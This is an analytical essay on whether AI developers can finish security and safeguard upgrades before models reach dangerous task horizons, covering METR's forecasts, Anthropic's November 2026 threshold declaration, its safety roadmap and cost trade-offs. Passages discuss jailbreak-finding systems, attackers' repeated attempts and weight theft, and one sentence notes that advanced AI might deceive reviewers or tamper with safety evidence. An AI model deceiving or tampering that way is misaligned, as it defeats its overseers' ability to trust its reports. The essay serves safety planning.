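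5. Therefore the developer lacks the protection for L months after the danger arrives, and in that time the best horizon grows to H* × 2^(L/D).

The argument is valid, but it depends less on the doubling time than people tend to think. A developer that waits until models reach the threshold before it starts preparing will be late by the full lead time, L, even if AI progress is slow. The doubling time determines only how much more capable models become during the delay. With a one-year lead time and a 2,000-hour threshold, the best models would reach about 20,000 hours by the end of the year at the fast rate and 6,600 at the slow one.

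If a developer starts today, the delay is instead L − W, and the doubling time becomes essential. The conclusion also depends much more on whether a dangerous threshold exists on the horizon scale and whether the trend will last. Those are claims about AI, whereas a developer can choose not to wait and can work to shorten the upgrades.

### Whether danger begins at some task horizon

No major developer's safety framework defines a threshold in hours. The nearest we have to an observed case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold, when the newest published horizon was about 40 hours, a fiftieth of the 2,000 hours in the example. For this danger, a developer relying on the example would therefore have expected 20 more months of warning when it had none. Anthropic based its announcement on the models it expected, and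 its unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but we can't be very confident that either fact explains a 50-fold gap.

Full automation of AI research is a separate danger, and it seems not to have arrived. METR (2026) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In June, METR had judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. So a developer needs a different H* for each danger, and for some dangers the horizon leaves out an ability that matters, such as judgment.

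Some dangers also need a different scale, because METR's suite of computing tasks is a reasonable guide to hacking but a poor one to laboratory biology. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If software and visual horizons both double every 3.6 months, a danger that depends on visual skill could arrive 19 to 24 months after one that depends on software alone.

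The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One more point on a benchmark may be a tiny improvement or a huge one. Fithian found something like this in METR's data, where difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Unequal units are a reason not to describe ten doublings as "ten times as much progress" as one. But a developer can still set a threshold on the horizon, as long as danger rises with the horizon and the horizon rises predictably with time.

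#### Success rates and repeated attempts

A 50% chance of success is an arbitrary threshold, and attackers would choose a different one from researchers. In METR's formula, if the slope β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 10% of 360-hour tasks. At that slope, a company that needs 80% reliability on 2,000-hour projects has to wait two more doublings, or about seven months, after the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

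An attacker may accept a much lower success rate. If failed attempts cost little and go unnoticed, the attacker can keep trying, and 20 attempts with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance of at least one success. Such an attacker could manage 2,000-hour tasks when the 50% horizon was about 220 hours, roughly 11 months sooner.

This probably overstates what repetition can do. A model's attempts at the same task are not independent, and GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. METR also notes that its curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately, so a figure for 10% success is mostly extrapolated from middling success rates. Still, repetition shortens the warning time more for cyberattacks, where an attacker can run many attempts at once, than for research, where someone has to check each result.

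#### Benchmarks and real work

Models do much worse on real work than their horizons suggest, which is a stronger objection to the yardstick. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

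When Naam compared the same models, he found gaps of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The gaps widened to 133-fold and 177-fold when he used the whole frontier as of September 1. He attributes part of this to selection, because people who build benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and those tasks are tidier than most work.

The extra warning from this correction depends on the units of H*. If a model is dangerous once it can do 2,000 hours of real work, and today's real-work horizon is 33 times shorter than the benchmark figure, the developer gains about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate. But if the developer set the 2,000-hour threshold on METR's scale, the correction adds no warning, because the threshold and today's horizon are already in the same units. In that case, a developer that corrects H0 but not H* will overestimate its warning by about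 18 months.

Naam's finding that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than predicted from June to October is potentially more important because it affects D, and a longer doubling time stretches the whole warning period instead of adding a fixed amount. But four months at one company is a short record, and the slow growth has to be weighed against Anthropic's experience. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and an addendum responds to the suggestion that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. Whatever the reason, METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic shows that models which struggle with long, messy projects may still speed up research considerably.

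#### Attackers who don't need the model

Models' time horizon is a poor guide to when their weights could be stolen, because the strongest states could mount their best operations before any model could do an hour's work. If one of these states already wants a developer's weights, the developer has no warning time, and an upgrade started today would be late by the full lead time L.

The horizon still affects attackers' motives, because more capable models are more worth stealing. It also affects how many attackers are dangerous. RAND's SL3 assumes a group of about ten people and SL4 about a hundred. If AI agents let the group of ten do the work of a hundred, an unchanged system that resisted criminals last year may fail against them this year. Cathedral's agents needed less than twelve hours to reach Anthropic's business systems, which suggests this is already happening at the lower levels.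 For this second effect, the relevant horizon is that of the best model the attacker can use, which could be a competitor's or one with freely available weights. Holding back its own model doesn't give a developer more time against an attacker who uses someone else's.

### Whether the trend will continue

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data much better. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no evidence of growth slowing, and without a slowdown there is no way to tell where such a curve would level off.

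Growth since then looks faster than a single exponential. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability and found acceleration in three, including METR's horizon. The best fit for the horizon was two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Some continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at each coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

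#### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that the pace has changed again. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up.

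The doubling times that Greenblatt gave for 2024 and 2025 average about 5.3 months. If horizons rise in step with the capability index behind this estimate, progress at twice that rate would cut the doubling time to 2.6 months. METR's range gives 1.8 to 4 months, with the published 3.6 months towards the slow end. The warning time from 40 to 2,000 hours would be 15 months at a doubling time of 2.6 months, down from 20 at 3.6 months.

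The public version of the index data supports more than one reading. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could show a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share release dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than they appear to.

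A one-time jump uses up some of a developer's warning time but leaves later doublings as long as before, whereas a steeper slope shortens every later doubling. On dprkay's reading, a doubling would take about 3.2 months after the jump. That is close to METR's published figure, so the disagreement matters less for planning than it might seem. The evidence that Anthropic redacted may give METR better reasons for its own reading.

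A small experiment supports the idea that newer models speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released four months apart. The pilot tested only one task, and that task had a clear numerical score, which is where AI is strongest. Computing power and decisions about what to try also limit the pace of research, so a company whose staff do such tasks 1.8 times as fast will speed up its overall progress by less than that.

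#### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

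Google DeepMind may have changed its view since. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the two companies may really have differed in October. If they did, the industry has no single doubling time. A developer should use its own pace to judge when its models will need stronger safeguards, and the fastest competitor's pace to judge what attackers may soon have.

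The cause of a speed-up also affects how long it will last. Money and electricity limit growth from buying more chips. The gains of the last two years came partly from rapid increases in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A developer can't keep multiplying the computing it devotes to this once it takes up a large share of the total. Growth from AI doing research could instead be self-reinforcing, with each generation of models arriving sooner than the last.

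#### If the doubling time keeps changing

We can put numbers on both possibilities. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

W = D × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

If D stays constant at 3.6 months, the 5.6 doublings from 40 to 2,000 hours take 20 months. If D starts at 3.6 months, they take about 16 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and about 26 if each is 10% longer. In all three cases, a one-year job would finish with time to spare and a five-year job would finish years late.

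The effect grows with the length of the forecast. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, but if each took 10% more, it would never do so. METR's list of limitations includes an example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which the assumption about how doubling times change can move the date of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

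### What a 2,000-hour task would mean

Extrapolating to very long tasks is also difficult because it isn't clear what those tasks are. METR's older suite had none longer than 30 hours, and the same list calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". The suite's tasks are self-contained, whereas people almost always collaborate on projects that last for months. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job without supervision, or it might need as much feedback as a manager normally gives. METR has no tasks that would distinguish between these two possibilities.

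Cotra argued on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the scale may break down sooner than that. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well, and they almost have to divide a project that takes several years. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, she reasons, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

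On Cotra's account, the warning time could be much shorter than the formula implies, so the vagueness of long horizons is not reassuring. Going from 40 to 80 hours takes one doubling, or 3.6 months. If "consistently" means 80% of the time and β is again 1, it takes three doublings, or 11 months. Both are well short of 20 months. Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed, since people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, and she guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might be a two-month task. So the horizon needed for year-long projects may lie between 80 and 2,000 hours, and the lower part of that range leaves too little time for a one-year upgrade that hasn't begun.

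### Forecasts that don't rely on the horizon

Given these problems, it helps to compare the result with forecasts made in other ways. The AI Futures Project once called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*), but most of the methods in the project's November update don't use task horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the team member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

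Their methods give widely different dates. Extending the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gives late 2027. The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 when the researchers keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and a later date when they also require a slower pace in May 2026. Counted from December 2026, these dates leave between two and about twelve months of warning. Most of these warning times are long enough for a developer to extend its filters to new dangers, but only the longest would allow a one-year security upgrade, and the developer would have to start now.

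The forecasts are not independent confirmation of METR's finding, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. They also published quickly and warn of possible errors in the modelling. Under their previous model, the speed-up they now infer had less than a 4% chance, even on the most aggressive settings, and they could not say with confidence why the model went wrong. Their forecasts moved by more than a year in three months and may move again, in either direction.

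Their slowest method, which extrapolates from staff reports of how much AI increases their output, gives mid-2028. A 3.6-month doubling time produces a 2,000-hour horizon around the same time, but this agreement depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of 2,000 hours.

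## Starting early and shortening the lead time

Developers have started work on safeguards before a model became dangerous, and they have been able to shorten that work. The argument that they will be late assumes otherwise on both points. Anthropic was building its ASL-3 filters at least seven months before it released a model that it thought might need them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published the next report, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, although it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold at which its policy required one. Developers have done much less in advance on the strongest security, where an early start matters most.

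### Early warnings and safety margins

To start early, a developer needs warning before models become dangerous. The usual method is to set an alert at a level of capability below the capability threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and it has to be wide enough for the developer to finish the work before models reach the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, quantified this margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set its warning thresholds so that a model that reached them would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

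Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses, as an example of ordinary progress, a ninefold rise in effective compute a year, with threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. At that pace, that sixfold margin gave ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or almost ten months. But a model that falls just short of the alarm in one test can be nearly four times past it by the next, which leaves a margin of only 1.5, or about two months. That may be enough time to extend a filter, but not to rebuild a network. If the pace of progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the sixfold margin gives five months at best and about one at worst.

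Anthropic also had trouble telling whether the margin existed. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. By May 2025 its policy let it release a model under the existing protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, but the policy didn't give a number for that distance. In the 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

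In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training. The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. OpenAI has relied more on forecasts, such as its June 2025 warning about biology.

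### Anthropic's declaration of November 10, 2026

METR describes Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research as an early-warning threshold. It can be met either by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or by a doubling of the pace of progress, which could come much sooner. Anthropic measures that pace against a baseline of at least three model generations, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

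In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

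*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's wider investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. Its central estimate was a doubling, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best task horizon grows by about 60% in 11 weeks. A developer that waited for such a study before starting a security upgrade would use up much of its warning time establishing that it needed the upgrade.

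Anthropic's securities filings changed quickly that autumn. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations. A day earlier, it had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

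Zinner also defends the use of expectations, because the research behind a group of models is over by the time their benchmark scores show a faster trend, so a company that waits for the scores will decide late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not disclosed which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it.

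The declaration probably gave little advance warning. METR's estimate for October was already a doubling, so on that estimate Anthropic made the declaration at about the time the acceleration happened. Taking expectations into account helps only if the company's forecasters predict the change and its leaders are willing to act on the forecast.

Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to pause, to reach SL4 or to meet any new deadline. Anthropic had already done or scheduled much of what it plans to do at this threshold, as listed in its policy. It had finished the first stage of its ambitious security research in September and a system for finding jailbreaks in its biological filters in October. It was already assessing its models' alignment and publishing risk reports. The largest unfinished item was the central log of AI development, due in January 2027. Anthropic wrote that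 it was still "evaluating the implications".

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company introduced it in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy. The table combines the current goals with those in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped.

| Area | Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
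|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Choose and begin one to three ambitious research projects | April 1, 2026 | Achieved; Anthropic reported two projects under way on April 2 |
| Security | Work out what isolated networks would require and cost | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Security | Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
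| Security | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open; Anthropic added data-centre and platform security in October |
| Safeguards | Report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Achieved March 29, with no dated goal to follow it |
| Safeguards | Find jailbreaks better than all outside bounty hunters together | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6 |
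| Safeguards | Investigate cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Alignment | Check training data and models against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Several areas | Record all critical AI development and have AI search the records | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Policy | Publish proposals for managing risk across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Anthropic considered it fulfilled as of July 8 |
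| Policy | Publish a proposal on evaluators placed inside companies | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Policy | Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open |

Claude's Constitution is a public document about how Claude should behave, separate from the lists Anthropic uses to train its filters. Anthropic kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also tried an automated check of a sample of training data for conflicts with the document. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Anthropic retired the whole alignment goal 18 days after the deadline, and its roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment.

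Anthropic reports that it achieved five of the six goals whose deadlines had passed, one of them after a postponement of four and a half months. That is a good record, although Anthropic graded itself and some of the early goals were small, such as choosing projects or writing a report. The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it because it was a research problem, but finished almost three months early.

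Anthropic's most important security goal, a broad strengthening of its security, is also the last one due, in July 2027. That is almost eight months after Anthropic declared its threshold met, or about two doublings at the fast rate. Anthropic has published neither the full list of improvements nor the RAND level it would reach by completing most of them. It also thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. On Anthropic's own dates, this goal could be among those it meets too late.

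#### How firmly the goals bind

In its policy, Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. Williams and Freund describe the roadmap as non-binding. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's so-called commitments aren't really commitments either. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, including the parts that readers took as firm promises.

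A company can still rewrite a goal after publishing it, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it, but outsiders can see the change. They learned of the delay to Anthropic's study of isolated networks only because the company keeps a log of changes, where it explained that it had moved the people to more urgent security work. Outsiders can't see changes to goals redacted from the public roadmap. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company, and they could object if it quietly weakened a redacted goal.

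OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tie protections to capabilities and give no calendar dates for putting them in place. A capability trigger comes sooner if AI advances faster, but it doesn't give a developer a date for starting slow work such as constructing a building. OpenAI has published target dates for the capability itself. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. A developer with such a target could count backwards from it to find when work on each protection has to start. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical levels for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

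### Building the slow parts first

A prepared option is a protection whose slow parts the developer completes in advance, so that it can finish the rest quickly. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target depends on one. Construction, negotiations with chip makers and staff vetting still take just as long, but they happen before the decision, when nobody is waiting for them.

Preparation can't remove the final steps of moving the weights, switching researchers to the new system and testing it by having someone try to break in. Prepared options also deteriorate as vetted employees leave and chips become outdated.

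Anthropic's work on isolated networks is a small example. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. It then built prototype environments, ran real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and examined the systems that would take longest to change. By October it had listed the controls it would need, had begun putting them into production, and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. This work covers much less than a whole company's research, and the work on buildings remains to be done. But Anthropic learned within months which parts were slow, without first committing to SL5.

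### Working on several security levels at once

RAND advises developers to begin work on the higher security levels while they are still finishing the lower ones. By RAND's figures, the lower levels take one year and the higher levels take five, so doing one after the other would take six years and doing both at once would take five. Overlapping the work saves at most the length of the shorter job, because no individual step gets faster.

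Developers can also start tests early. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to test whether a model needed protections stronger than ASL-3 while it was still upgrading the model to ASL-3. A developer that waits for the upgrade to finish before running that test adds the whole testing period to its lead time.

Parallel work needs more people, and skilled security engineers are scarce, which is why Anthropic's network study fell behind schedule in May. The company may well have been right to put its general security improvements first, since fixing a weakness in current systems matters more than planning for future ones. But a developer that makes this choice every time will never start the slow work. A small team that managers can't reassign would avoid this problem at modest cost.

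Some early work also has to be redone. Elaborate software controls for an open network may be worth little once the developer moves to an isolated one, so it makes sense to choose the final design before building the intermediate stage. Other early work, such as insider-threat programmes and lists of who can access the weights, is useful at every security level.

### A government crash effort

A government can shorten the steps that depend on permission, priority and information, such as procurement and staff vetting, and it can also speed up construction. The US Army built the Pentagon in about 16 months during the Second World War, which suggests that the usual time for a large secure building depends partly on how much disruption and expense people will accept.

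Testing is harder to speed up than production. In 2020 the US government paid for the manufacture of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so that doses would be ready when the trials ended, which saved months of production time. Moderna's main trial still took almost five months from its start to authorisation, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Similarly, a government could pay for secure data centres before engineers had settled the design, but testers would still need time to attack them. More money also wouldn't guarantee a reliable way to screen training data.

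A crash effort also starts late because a government has to be convinced first. Officials took about a day to act against Fable 5 in June, but they only had to issue an order. A programme that costs tens of billions of dollars needs a budget, an agency to run it and perhaps new laws. Settling those arrangements is the most useful thing a government could do before an emergency.

### Using AI to do the work

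Anthropic's system for finding jailbreaks is the clearest evidence that AI can shorten the time a protective measure takes. Anthropic compared it with the bounty programmes for its biological filters that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

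A developer could use such a system to test a filter every few days instead of once before a release. People may still be better at finding faults that the eight questions don't cover, such as the fault outside the filter that bounty hunters found in the 2025 prototype. The comparison also covered only biological filters, and jailbreaks for cyberattacks may differ.

AI can help with other digital work too, including drafting a safety case, but it can't make concrete set faster or get a former employer to answer a vetting call. If AI can do a share a of the work and does it k times as fast, the lead time falls from L to

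L′ = L × (1 − a + a/k)

If AI could do 40% of the work in a one-year security upgrade ten times as fast, the upgrade would take 7.7 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, the upgrade would take 7.2 months, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. If AI could do 80% of the work in a two-month filter project ten times as fast, the project would take about 17 days. These shares are illustrative, but they show why AI should help much more with safeguards than with the highest levels of physical security.

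The same AI also makes the danger arrive sooner. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. Suppose that AI cuts the security upgrade from 12 months to 7.7 and halves the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8. The upgrade then spans 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, so the developer finishes it sooner but further behind the models. To keep up, the developer has to move enough AI labour into protection to cut its lead times by at least the same factor as the doubling time, and it can't do that for work that is mostly construction.

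Attackers benefit too, because a criminal with a comparable jailbreak system might find in two days what used to take months. The developer still has some advantages. It can attack its own filters without limit before a release, while an outsider risks losing an account with every attempt. It can also restrict its newest model to trusted users at first, which gives those users time to repair their own systems. These advantages shrink once attackers have a capable model with open weights, and they don't help a developer that finds flaws faster than it can fix them.

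Safety work becomes harder to trust as AI does more of it. Anthropic warns that AI systems at its research threshold may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and may also be able to deceive people or tamper with evidence, so it recommends very high standards of evidence for such systems. A safety case that an AI wrote in a day could therefore take longer to review than one that people wrote in a month. AI can help reviewers read documents and repeat calculations, but it can't replace the independence of an outside assessor. The assessor also has to negotiate access and redactions with the company.

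### What it costs to start too soon

Early work may be wasted if the danger comes later than expected or takes a different form. A developer that waits keeps its money, learns more about what it needs and can buy newer equipment. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm a delay would do.

Here is a simple comparison, in which every number is an assumption:

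- The upgrade takes 12 months and costs $600 million.
- The danger arrives after at least a year with probability p, or else it doesn't arrive before the upgrade is obsolete and the developer has wasted the money.
- A developer without the upgrade holds its model back when the danger arrives, and loses $200 million for each month until the upgrade is ready.

A developer that starts upgrading now pays $600 million whether or not the danger comes. One that waits for the danger pays nothing if it never comes, but otherwise pays $600 million for the upgrade and loses $2.4 billion during the delay. If p is the probability that the danger comes, the expected cost of waiting is p × $3 billion, so starting now is cheaper if p is above 20%.

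The developer could also do part of the work early. Suppose it spends $60 million of the total now on design, a site and talks with suppliers, and this cuts the remaining work from twelve months to eight. If the danger comes, it pays the other $540 million and loses $1.6 billion while it finishes. Its expected cost is $60 million + p × $2.14 billion.

| Chance that the danger arrives in time to matter | Start now | Prepare the slow parts | Wait |
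|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600 million | $167 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $274 million | $300 million |
| 20% | $600 million | $488 million | $600 million |
| 30% | $600 million | $702 million | $900 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $1,130 million | $1,500 million |

Waiting is the cheapest option if the probability of danger is below about 7%. Between 7% and 25%, it is cheapest to prepare the slow parts of the upgrade, and above 25% it is cheapest to build everything now. So a developer that thinks the danger fairly unlikely still has good reason to spend a tenth of the full upgrade's cost on preparing the slow parts. FutureSearch's estimate of about 30% for Google DeepMind would be just enough to justify the full upgrade, if that upgrade were the right protection for automated AI research.

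The result depends on when the danger arrives. If it came after six months, a developer that started now would still be six months late. It would avoid only half the loss, so starting the full upgrade now would be cheaper than waiting only if the chance of danger were above 33%. The example also leaves out interest and the cost of running the finished system, both of which favour waiting.

The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else, which probably matters more. The $200 million a month is what the company loses by holding back its model. The company could avoid that loss by releasing the model without protection and putting other people at risk, so starting late might seem to cost it little while doing great harm to society. If fines or liability doubled the monthly cost of being late, the break-even chance in the original example would fall from 20% to 11%.
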